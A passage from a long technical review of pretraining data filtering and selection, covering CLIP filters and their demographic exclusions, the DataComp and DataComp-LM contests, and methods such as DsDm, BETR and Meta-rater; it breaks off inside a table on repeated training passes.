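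How well a filter worked depended on the data used to train it. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a cleaned collection, and replaced more and more of them with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' own accuracy fell steadily as the share of unfiltered pairs grew, but even a small share was enough to make a filter select a dataset only slightly better than the unfiltered pool. One possible explanation is that a filter trained on mismatched captions no longer gives them low scores, though it can still recognise objects in images.

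The experiments also compared CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its text, with classifiers like those developers use to filter text, which look for images resembling a reference set. With Conceptual 12M as the reference set, filtering with classifiers raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to between 20.3% and 21.8%. Filtering with a CLIP model trained on the same collection raised it much more, to 28.9%.

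Fang and colleagues trained their best filter on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then on ImageNet and two collections of captioned photographs. The test portions of all three are among the contest's 38 tests. The filter's top-scoring 15% of CommonPool became a dataset called DFN-2B. A model trained on it reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.2 points above DataComp-1B, but the average over all the tests rose by only 0.6 points. In a smaller experiment, the extra training on those three collections added 5.4 points on ImageNet and 1.0 on average. Much of the filter's lead therefore probably came from aiming at particular tests. Likewise, *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier* found that this filter beat a newer one on one test set, and suggests the reason may be that the verified captions included many names of pet breeds.

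Adding the 357 million verified pairs to DFN-2B made almost no difference to the final model (81.3% on ImageNet instead of 81.4%). Those pairs had already improved DFN-2B because they were used to train its filter.

### Who the CLIP filter leaves out

These scores don't show which pairs a filter discards. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the CLIP filter with the 0.243 threshold to the smallest pool and measured the pass rate (the share of pairs kept) for different kinds of content. The average pass rate is 30% by design.

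English captions passed the filter 48% of the time, the highest rate of any language. They made up 35.5% of the pool, so they must make up about 57% of what the filter keeps. Spanish, Dutch and French came next, and non-Western languages generally did worse. These results are unsurprising because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. But developers had used the same kind of filter to build the multilingual part of LAION-5B, a dataset meant partly to help with languages with little data.

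Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other words for groups of people. C4's banned-word list had the same effect, but this filter used no such list. A photograph rarely shows anyone's sexual orientation, so an accurate caption that mentions it may still match the picture poorly, and the filter then removes the pair.

Hong and colleagues also ran a commercial face analyser on 100,000 images and examined the 11,000 in which it detected exactly one face. Faces that the software labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. The researchers call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removed proportionally more of a group that was already smaller. But when they sorted the faces by race using CLIP's vectors, images in the Black group had the highest pass rate,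 and images in the white group, by far the largest, had the second lowest.

All these labels come from software that makes mistakes, and Hong and colleagues stress that a difference in pass rates doesn't prove that CLIP responds to the group itself. Some groups may appear more often on sites with careful captions. The results for websites make this plausible. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 points above the next, and a marketplace where teachers sell worksheets also had a high pass rate. Businesses like these have a strong reason to describe their images accurately, because customers find them through search. They also usually charge for them, so the filter tends to keep material whose owners are likely to object to its use.

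The audit didn't involve training any models, so it can't show how much the missing pairs matter. It also shows that the standard is hard to inspect, because a CLIP score depends on what CLIP learned from 400 million pairs that OpenAI never released. A perplexity score similarly depends on the text used to train the language model.

### DataComp-LM: the same contest for text

An image can be checked against its caption, but a web page usually has nothing similar to check it against, and Fang and colleagues said it was unclear what could replace that check for text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a contest to find out. Its pool is all of Common Crawl up to the end of 2022, so almost all of the text predates ChatGPT. The pool contains 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens.

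There are five scales. The smallest trains a model with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, and the largest trains one with 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens. Researchers measure such budgets in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, with the approximation

training FLOPs = 6 × parameters × tokens.

This gives 2 × 10¹⁹ for the smallest scale and 1.1 × 10²² for the largest, nearly 600 times as many. The models take 53 tests. The main measure, called Core, averages 22 of them that give stable results even for small models, and adjusts each for guessing:

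adjusted score = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (1 − accuracy of guessing).

A model that answers 62.5% of four-option questions correctly would score (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5, or 50 on the scale used below.

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments of their own. When they trained 7-billion-parameter models on existing datasets, the one trained on RefinedWeb scored 36.9, ahead of those trained on RedPajama (35.3), Dolma (35.0) and C4 (34.2). RefinedWeb contains only web pages, while RedPajama and Dolma include Wikipedia and other curated sources, so the result supports Penedo and colleagues' case for filtered web text.

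One of the largest differences came from how text was extracted from pages, rather than which pages were chosen. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text for each page, but developers can also extract it from the page's code themselves. Some text that looks low-quality comes from a decent page whose menus and buttons were left in. With the same rule-based filters, models trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7, and those trained on text from two better extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5.

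### Eight ways to choose pages, one recipe

Li and colleagues then tested filters that use a model or a link graph, all on top of RefinedWeb's rules and with 1.4-billion-parameter models:

| Filter | What it keeps | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond RefinedWeb's steps | Everything left | 27.5 |
| PageRank | The fifth of pages that other pages are likeliest to link to | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | Pages that don't repeat the content of others | 27.1 |
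| Classifier using embeddings | Pages whose embeddings resemble good examples | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model calls helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Text that is predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Text in which such a model finds the right word among its likely choices | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | Pages whose words resemble good examples | 30.2 |

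The table compares several definitions of quality on one scale. PageRank is the closest to source credibility, since a link is a kind of recommendation, and it did worse than no filter. This is evidence against using links to choose training data, but not against every form of vetting. Perplexity did fairly well, although Marion's and Ankner's experiments had found that the most predictable text was the worst. This may be partly because the reference model was trained on curated text. Li and colleagues had too little computing power to repeat most runs, so a gap of 2 or 3 points is probably meaningful, but a gap of 0.2 is not.

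The best-performing method was also one of the simplest. It used fastText, a program that classifies text by its words and, in this case, by pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random pages from their version of RefinedWeb, and the other half, from OpenHermes 2.5 and the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, served as examples of good text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* points out that these instructions and answers are very different from the encyclopedic and book-like prose of earlier reference sets.

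The choice of examples made more difference than the choice of program. These are results for 7-billion-parameter models when the classifier kept the top 10% of pages:

| Good examples | Core score |
|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

RefinedWeb scored 36.9 at this scale with no classifier. Li and colleagues extracted the text differently for the two experiments, so the comparison is rough, but filtering by likeness to Wikipedia or to pages linked from Reddit seems to have been no better than not filtering, and may have been worse. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, saw smaller effects of the same kind at Nvidia. They used DSIR, a form of importance sampling that matches the word frequencies of a reference set. Adding two scientific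 collections to a reference set of Wikipedia and books lowered average accuracy from 54.7% to 54.0%, slightly below the 54.3% they got without DSIR.

Most of the contest's tests consist of questions, and so do the winning examples. The classifier may have succeeded partly because it finds pages that explain things in response to a question, which helps a model on these tests. This fits the evidence that a classifier's score measures a page's suitability for particular tests at least as much as its general quality.

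The Core score rose as Li and colleagues filtered more strictly, from 38.7 with the top 20% of pages to 39.8 with the top 15% and 41.0 with the top 10%, the strictest threshold they tried. On the average of all 53 tests, 15% was marginally better than 10% (21.5 against 21.4). They chose 10%, which produced DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens. That is only 1.6% of the pool, because rules and the removal of duplicates had discarded most of the pool before the classifier was applied.

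Many near-copies still remained. A stricter check across the whole dataset would have removed 85% of its documents, but keeping them didn't seem to hurt the models. Li and colleagues suggest that only large numbers of copies do harm, or that aggressive removal also discards good pages.

They also tested whether trusted sources still help once the web pages are well filtered. They replaced a third of each dataset with Wikipedia, books, papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites:

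| Web pages | Core score, web only | Core score with curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Curated sources added less as the web pages got better, and they lowered the score when combined with DCLM-Baseline. Whether a source counts as high-quality by this measure therefore depends on the data it replaces. Xie makes this argument against scoring documents one at a time.

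### The 7-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues trained their final model, which has 7 billion parameters, on 2.6 trillion tokens, and it scored 64% on MMLU. The best earlier model with public training data, MAP-Neo, had scored 57% after training on 4.5 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after training on 15 trillion. By the formula above, Llama 3 used (8 × 15) / (7 × 2.6) ≈ 6.6 times as much compute to train.

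Not all of this was due to the filter. Li and colleagues added collections of code and mathematics, and for the last 200 to 270 billion tokens of the main run they switched to a mixture of 30% mathematics and 70% web pages that had passed a stricter threshold. MMLU accuracy rose from about 52% to 63% during this stage. They also lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) during the stage, which usually improves results by itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data.

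Models trained on 280 billion tokens of a single dataset give a cleaner comparison. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. SmolLM2's developers used a similar number of tokens but a smaller model, and found that FineWeb-Edu gave the higher MMLU score. Both comparisons used nominally the same datasets, so the ranking must also depend on something else, perhaps model size or how each team presented the questions.

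Li and colleagues checked whether leaked test questions could explain their results. They removed passages that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, retrained the model, and found that scores on both tests rose slightly.

### Sixteen researchers judge 499 pages

To test on a small scale whether experts could build an excellent dataset by choosing the good pages, Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge 499 random pages that had already passed the rule-based filters. Three people marked each page as good or bad for training a language model. The instructions linked to the tests used to evaluate the model and included examples. A noodle recipe and a rather clumsy article on travel guides were labeled good, while a schedule for a telephone prayer line and an advertisement for a radio show were bad.

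The judges agreed with one another 71% of the time. Li and colleagues treated the majority vote as correct and computed each filter's AUC, the chance that it scores a good page above a bad one. They then compared the AUCs with the Core scores of models trained on the pages each filter selected.

There was no apparent relationship between how well a filter agreed with people and how well the model trained on its selection performed. AskLLM agreed best with people, with an AUC of about 82%, but its selection led to a Core score of only about 28.5. Several fastText classifiers led to scores above 31, and those with the highest and lowest scores had about the same AUC, 73%. The relationship was just as weak on individual tests. Closer agreement with people was associated with slightly better results on StrategyQA, which needs several steps of reasoning, and with worse results on SQuAD, a reading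 test.

Li and colleagues suspect that people choose too narrow a range of pages. The two measures also differ, because AUC depends on how well a filter orders the whole sample, while a filter that keeps 15% of the pages only needs to get the top of its list right. It could order the worst pages almost at random and still select an excellent dataset. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers shouldn't choose a filter by its agreement with people, but weaker evidence that people can't recognise useful text. Testing that would require training a model on pages that people had picked, and 499 pages are far too few.

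### Newer datasets

DCLM-Baseline was the best open dataset of its kind in 2024, but others have since overtaken it. A later version of the *DataComp-LM* paper names WebOrganizer, Nemotron-CC and Olmo 2 as projects that improved on it using its benchmark or methods. DCLM-Baseline relies on rule-based filters, but Nemotron-CC doesn't apply them to pages its classifiers have chosen. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), Nemotron-CC's developers found that this kept more text without lowering test results. Reflection AI's 2026 classifier has also outperformed DCLM's.

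Further selection can improve DCLM's data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares a new filter with random selection from DCLM. For models with 1.34 billion parameters, the filter raised average accuracy from 55.6% to 58.1%.

### Do the tests stand for the intended use?

Judging a dataset by its rank assumes that the tests represent what people will do with the model, and there is some evidence that they do. Fang and colleagues used two CLIP models as the visual part of a system that answers questions about pictures, a task the 38 tests don't cover. The system got 48.3% of one set of questions right with the model trained on DFN-2B and 45.5% with OpenAI's CLIP. After Li and colleagues trained their final language model to follow instructions, it did about as well as a comparable Mistral model on a test of open-ended requests, but worse than Llama 3.

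However, the average hides large differences between uses. Across the datasets in the image contest, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with the average of all 38 tests, but a negative correlation with some individual tests. At the largest scale, DataComp-1B had the best average. The filter from LAION-2B, an earlier dataset, came third overall but did better than DataComp-1B at matching images with captions (62.0 against 60.8), so a developer building an image search engine would have reason to prefer it.

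### Do small models rank data as large ones do?

Few researchers can afford the largest scale, so most entrants develop their filters on small models and assume the ranking will hold for larger ones. In the image contest, rankings at different scales had correlations of 0.71 to 0.90, with the lowest between the scales furthest apart. In the text contest, Li and colleagues compared ten datasets and found that scores for 7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with scores for 400-million-parameter models and 0.98 with scores for 3-billion-parameter models.

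These correlations are high partly because some of the filters are bad enough that the difference shows even with a small model. Choosing between the best few is harder. The combination of filters that produced DataComp-1B came only fourth of seven at the smallest scale, so an entrant who tested it there would probably have given up on it. It kept 1.4 million pairs at that scale, which may have been too few to cover enough subjects.

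Neither contest covers the amounts of compute used to train the largest models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares the unfiltered pool with other datasets, including DCLM-Baseline, and reports that the pool goes from worst to best when models are trained with enough compute.

### What happens to abilities nobody tests

A ranking also leaves out whatever the tests don't measure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics, and attribute this to their focus on understanding language. Even with the added mathematics, their final model solved only 2.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. It solved 52.5% after training on instructions, so this weakness was fairly easy to repair. Other omissions may be harder to repair, since further training can't easily restore a language or dialect that the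 filter removed.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* measured how selecting data for some tests affects accuracy on others. For its 1.34-billion-parameter models, selecting from DCLM with DSIR gave 61.7% accuracy on the targeted tests, compared with 61.2% for random selection. On the other tests, DSIR's accuracy was 41.8%, lower than random selection's 45.8%. A contest that used only the targeted tests would have ranked DSIR above random selection. The loss isn't inevitable, because the study's own filter improved accuracy on both groups of tests.

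Hong and colleagues make a related objection to the image contest. Its organisers call a filter effective when it raises a model's scores on tests that mostly involve recognising objects. These tests don't measure whether the model produces toxic content or protects privacy. They also use English labels and captions, so discarding every other language does little to lower an entrant's score.

One of DataComp's 38 tests, Dollar Street, uses photographs of household objects from homes around the world, including some without internet access. Gadre and colleagues found that models with higher average accuracy on this test had a larger gap between that average and their accuracy on photographs from the poorest homes. DataComp averages accuracy on the poorest homes with 37 other results, so a filter can widen the gap and still rank first.

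## DsDm, BETR and Meta-rater: choosing data by its measured effect

DataComp's entrants still have to guess which pages will help. Their results show how good the guess was, but not which pages to add or drop next. In another group of methods, the developer chooses target tasks, estimates how each document would change a model's results on them, and trains on the documents with the best estimates, whatever their source or style.

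### The selection problem

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, treat the choice of data as an optimisation problem. Suppose a developer has a pool of documents and can train on k of them. For any training set S, let

L(S) = the expected loss on the target tasks of a model trained on S,

averaged over the test examples and over chance differences between training runs. The developer wants

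S* = the set of k documents from the pool with the lowest L(S).

Grammar, reputation and truth matter here only if they affect the loss.

Nobody can solve this problem directly. No formula gives L(S) for a neural network, so the only way to find it is to train a model on S and test it. There are also too many possible sets to test them all. Even a pool of 100 documents has about 17 trillion subsets of 10, and the pool for DsDm was 217 million pieces of text from C4.

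### DsDm: one number for each document

DsDm, short for dataset selection with datamodels, replaces L(S) with an estimate that is easy to minimise. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a trained model's loss from a list of what it trained on. DsDm uses a simple sum:

predicted loss = θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is 1 if document i is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, and θᵢ is that document's estimated effect. The set with the lowest predicted loss is just the k documents with the smallest θ.

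Suppose there are three documents and room for two: the beekeeper's page (A), a page of questions and answers about pollination (B), and an advertisement (C). A developer trains a model on each pair and tests it on questions about bees:

| Training set | Measured loss | Datamodel |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 | θ_A + θ_B |
| A and C | 3.4 | θ_A + θ_C |
| B and C | 3.2 | θ_B + θ_C |

The solution is θ_A = 1.6, θ_B = 1.4 and θ_C = 1.8, so DsDm would choose A and B. Only the differences between these values matter. For example, replacing the advertisement with the questions and answers lowers the predicted loss by 0.4.

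The datamodel saves no work here, because the developer has already trained on every pair. But there are 155 million ways to choose a training set of 15 documents from 30, and still only 30 effects to estimate.

The sum is an approximation because it counts each document's effect as the same whatever else is in the training set. Xie's objection to scoring documents one at a time therefore still applies.

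Even estimating the effects by training on many subsets would take too much computation for 217 million pieces of text. Engstrom and colleagues instead used four small models, with 125 million parameters each. They calculated how training on each piece would change a model's parameters, and used this to estimate the piece's effect on performance at the target tasks. They then trained larger models on the text selected using these estimates.

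### Trusted text against random text

In their first experiment, Engstrom and colleagues chose data for one task at a time. On each of four tasks, a model with 125 million parameters trained on DsDm's selection did at least about as well as a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on random text with ten times as much compute. They also tried DSIR and a classifier like GPT-3's, which both look for text with words similar to those in the target task. On two of the four tasks, neither method reliably beat random selection.

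DsDm's choices often looked odd. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the word-matching methods chose passages about the Greek Bible and a medieval church, while DsDm chose a leather sofa advertisement that includes a question to the reader and a garbled dictionary entry for "adventurer". DsDm also rated some question-and-answer passages very low, and a model trained on the text it ranked lowest did worse than one trained on random text.

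The second experiment tested selection for general use. DsDm's targets were SQuAD, Jeopardy (quiz questions) and LAMBADA (completing passages). The classifier and DSIR used Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as their reference set, as GPT-3's developers had done. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of models with 1.3 billion parameters on the three benchmarks in each category. The last column gives results for a larger model trained with twice the compute.

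| Benchmarks | Random | Classifier | DSIR | DsDm | Random, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| All 15 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

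Choosing pages by their similarity to trusted text did slightly worse than choosing them at random. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that this method makes the data cleaner but less varied. C4's rules had already removed most of the obvious junk, so these filters could improve the data less than they could improve raw web pages.

DsDm matched random selection that used twice the compute, but nearly all of its gain came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories closest to SQuAD and Jeopardy. The choice of targets can't fully explain this gain, because neither the classifier nor DSIR beat random selection when the researchers gave them the same three tasks as a reference set.

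### Exact effects instead of estimates

A later method calculates the effects exactly. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) give every training example a weight. They work out how a tiny change in each weight would alter the finished model's loss, following the change through every step of training. Then they adjust the weights and repeat.

The calculation runs backwards from the last training step and needs the model's state at every step. Storing all those states would normally take far too much space, so the researchers' program saves a few and reruns parts of the training to recover the others. For 1,000 steps, it could keep roughly 30 states at a time and run the training about four times. The calculation often gave infinite or useless values with ordinary training routines, so the researchers also had to design smoother routines.

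On the smallest scale of the DataComp image contest, the method's selection improved results twice as much as the previous leader's. The method can handle models with billions of parameters, but only over thousands of training steps. Pretraining a large language model usually takes many more.

### BETR: pages that resemble test questions

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, took a cheaper approach. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), doesn't estimate each document's effect. It assumes that documents similar to a benchmark's questions will help with that benchmark, and the researchers tested this assumption by training more than 500 models. BETR works in four steps:

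1. Take 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and the practice questions that come with the chosen benchmarks. Turn both into embeddings.
2. For each question, rank the documents by similarity. Score each document by its best rank for any question.
3. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top-scoring 10% of these documents.
4. Score the whole pool with the classifier and keep the best pages, normally 10% of the tokens.

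To reach the top 10%, a document had to be among roughly the 200 closest to at least one of the more than 14,000 questions. The beekeeper's page could qualify by being that close to a single question about mites.

DsDm found that similarity to the target tasks was often not enough, and BETR's details may explain why it did better. Scoring each document by its closest match to any benchmark question gave an average accuracy of 62.2% on ten standard benchmarks, compared with 58.2% when the score rewarded moderate similarity to many questions. Using a classifier trained directly to tell benchmark questions from web pages gave only 59.7%. The classifier could tell them apart 99.5% of the time, probably because it could recognize the questions by their format, so it had little need to learn what they were about.

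Mizrahi and colleagues express the gain as a compute multiplier, where 2 means that a model reaches the same accuracy with half the compute. On DCLM's pool of web pages, BETR had a multiplier of 4.7 over no filtering and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline's classifier. On Nemotron-CC's pool, the multiplier over no filtering was again 4.7, but it varied by benchmark, from 10.4 for ARC-Easy to 1.8 for WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Selection may help more with factual questions like those in ARC-Easy because the relevant facts are concentrated in particular documents, whereas almost any text gives practice with pronouns.

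The researchers also used BETR to find pages resembling well-known collections. Each model had 7 billion parameters, and accuracy is the average on the same ten benchmarks:

| Target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 56.0% |
| Code from GitHub | 52.3% |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9% |
| DCLM's instructions and Reddit explanations | 60.2% |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9% |

Likeness to Wikipedia again made no difference, this time with a larger model, a different pool and embeddings in place of word counts.

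### Meta-rater: weighting 25 scores at once

*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines 25 scores instead of choosing among them, and uses small models to determine how much each should count. Eleven are text features, such as the number of sentences and the share of words without letters. Three measure similarity to books, Wikipedia and mathematical text. The other eleven are ratings from trained models, including the FineWeb-Edu classifier's score, QuRating's four scores, and new ratings for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness.

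The combined score of a page is

w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + w₂₅Q₂₅,

where each Q is one of the scores and each w is its weight. To find good weights, Zhuang and colleagues:

1. chose 25 weights at random, selected the pages with the highest combined scores, trained a model with 18 million parameters on them, and measured its loss on held-out text;
2. repeated this with different weights, finding little further benefit beyond 256 models;
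3. fitted a regression that predicts the loss from the weights;
4. used the regression to search many more combinations, and averaged the best ones.

They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens selected from SlimPajama and tested them on eight tasks:

| Data selected by | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 43.8% |
| Random selection, 60 billion tokens | 45.7% |
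| QuRating's educational value | 46.2% |
| All 25 scores, equal weights | 44.7% |
| 11 model ratings, learned weights | 46.6% |
| All 25 scores, learned weights | 47.0% |

Meta-rater beat random selection by 1.7 points for a model with 3.3 billion parameters and by 3.1 points for one with 7.2 billion. At the smaller scale, it also beat MATES, which, like DsDm, estimates each document's effect on the model. MATES did no better than random selection in this comparison, so estimating effects doesn't guarantee a better dataset.

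The learned weights are spread across all three families:

| Family | Number of scores | Total weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text features | 11 | 46.6% | Share of words without letters, 4.9% |
| Likeness to trusted text | 3 | 13.3% | Wikipedia, 4.7% |
| Model ratings | 11 | 40.4% | QuRating's educational value, 5.6% |

These totals are a poor guide to how much each family contributed, because they mostly reflect how many scores it contains. All but three of the scores have weights between 3.7% and 5.6%. The exceptions are cleanliness (1.2%), average word length (0.7%) and writing style (0.05%). QuRating's own experiments had also found writing style to be of little use. Many of the scores also overlap. For example, the likeness scores have correlations above 0.95 with one another, so the regression can shift weight between them with little effect.

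Selecting data by the model ratings alone improved accuracy over random selection by 2.8 points, and adding the other 14 scores raised the gain to 3.2. The text features and likeness scores therefore added little to the ratings, despite having most of the weight. Zhuang and colleagues didn't report a model trained on data selected by text features alone, which might also have done well.

It is harder to explain why equal weights did so much worse, since the learned weights are nearly equal. Dropping three unhelpful scores may matter more than adjusting the weights of the rest, or part of the gap may be due to chance.

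Any weighted sum can also favour pages that are good in the same way. *Learning from the Best, Differently* reports that models trained on the highest-scoring pages did worse than those trained on a sample from a broader range, because the top pages were too alike. Its method converts eleven overlapping ratings into uncorrelated scores and selects the best pages on each of four of these. This beat random selection by about 3 points. Averaging the same four scores and taking the top pages did at least 3 points worse than random selection.

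### Does this train for the test?

Each of these methods favours data that improves a chosen measurement, so a good result on that measurement may exaggerate how useful the data is. Leaked test questions don't seem to inflate BETR's results. Mizrahi and colleagues got almost the same accuracy by targeting the benchmarks' practice questions (62.3%) as by targeting the test questions (62.4%), and removing web text that overlapped with the tests changed the result by only 0.2 points.

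The data could still suit those tests and little else. To check, the researchers targeted either the ten standard benchmarks or 39 others, and tested each model on both groups. These models had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Data selected by | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline's classifier | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
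| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

Targeting the ten standard benchmarks made the model worse at everything else, even though those benchmarks cover science, general knowledge, common sense and language. Mizrahi and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law. Targeting the 39 didn't cause this harm, and the resulting model roughly matched the one trained on DCLM-Baseline on ten benchmarks that weren't used to select the data. Variety seems to explain the difference. Targeting up to five of the 39 brought little improvement on the held-out tests, but adding more reliably helped.

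*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* shows that a filter can raise benchmark scores using only word frequencies. The filter compares how often words appear in the training data and in seven target benchmarks. When the researchers used this measure to keep 80%, 60%, 40% and then 20% of DCLM's pages, accuracy on the target benchmarks rose at every step. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks rose and fell with no clear trend.

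Mizrahi and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing that developers already select data for benchmarks, only less openly. DCLM's developers, for example, tried several sets of good examples and kept the one that led to the best scores. Naming the target benchmarks at least lets other people check what the selection favours, and Xie's proposal to hold back a second set gives a way to measure how much performance on other benchmarks suffers. But many of BETR's held-out benchmarks use the same question-and-answer format as its targets, and the researchers didn't test whether the gains last after a model has been trained to follow instructions, when it is closer to what people will use.

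### A document's value depends on the model

A document's effect can also change during training. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that text which taught a model an ability may be redundant once the model has it, while other text becomes useful only after the model has learned the basics. They therefore define a document's value relative to the current model, the rest of the data and the remaining budget, so the documents that helped most in the past aren't necessarily the ones to train on next.

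A whole document can also be the wrong unit to score. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic output back to its training data. Dropping the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. When the researchers instead penalised particular tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

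Matlin and colleagues want researchers to work out why certain data helps and turn the explanation into a filter that works on new collections. They propose comparing such filters with less compute-intensive ones at equal total compute, counting the compute used to discover them. That accounting matters for Meta-rater. Its model with 1.3 billion parameters needed half as many tokens to match one trained on randomly selected data, but rating the pool took almost three times as much compute as the shorter training saved. The ratings save compute overall only if developers reuse them or train much larger models.

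### Larger models need less filtering

The amount of compute also affects how strict a filter should be. Mizrahi and colleagues used BETR to keep the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of Nemotron-CC's tokens, and fitted a formula for the best share at a training budget of C FLOPs:

best share to keep (in per cent) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25.

This gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 13% at 10²² and about 22% at 10²³. Ten times more compute means keeping about 1.8 times as much text. The formula assumes that model size and training data grow together. When the researchers trained a model of fixed size on more and more text, the best share rose much more slowly, so model size seems to account for most of the trend. A small model may learn too little from messy or unusual pages to make them worth the training time.

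The models behind the fit were trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the figures for larger budgets are projections. Nait Saada and colleagues, who found no such trend, think this probably explains the disagreement. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of text, but the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens. Developers often train on more than 15 trillion, so a strict filter would force them to repeat the same pages many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* examines whether developers should filter at all when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

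## Training on unfiltered Common Crawl: whether quality depends on scale

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* points out that DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are too few to train a 1-trillion-parameter model efficiently, even with several passes through the data. A developer with enough compute for such a model can make more passes anyway, or loosen the filter and train on pages it had rejected.

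### How fast good data loses its value

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this choice with DataComp's pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. DataComp fixes the length of training at 128 million pairs, but they varied it from 32 million to 640 million and averaged each model's accuracy over 18 tests.

One of their filters copied the LAION datasets' rule of keeping only image-text pairs with a CLIP score above 0.28, which left about a tenth of the pool. After 128 million training pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered data had 7.5% higher average accuracy than the model trained on the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million, the model trained on the unfiltered pool was ahead. By then it had seen each of its pairs three or four times, while the model trained on the filtered data had seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

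Other thresholds showed the same pattern. Keeping the top 10% or 20% by CLIP score worked best in the shortest training runs, and keeping 40% worked worst. In the longest runs, the order reversed.

To predict where the order changes, Goyal and colleagues started from a standard formula for a model's error after it has seen n examples:

error = a × n^b + d,

where a, b and d are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the error falls. They then assumed that b halves after every τ repeats of the same data, so that after k repeats it is

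b × (1/2)^(k/τ).

In one set of fits, b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth tenth. If τ were 4, four repeats would halve b for the best tenth to −0.09, and the model would then learn more from fresh pairs in the fourth tenth. In the actual fits, the best tenth fell behind after about four passes.

These numbers may not apply to language models. CLIP learns by comparing images with many captions, so doubling the dataset quadruples the possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that with a pool ten times larger, it might take many more passes before the unfiltered data produces a better model than the filtered data.

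### Repeating good pages instead of adding worse ones

For text, repetition seems to do less harm. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with DCLM's version of RefinedWeb, which contains DCLM-Baseline and is about ten times larger. Across a range of compute budgets, ten passes through DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one pass through RefinedWeb with the same compute, provided that the researchers increased the weight decay. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its data.

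The table gives Core scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 252 billion tokens in total, so more passes over the data meant less distinct text.

| Passes through DCLM-Baseline text | Normal weight decay | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
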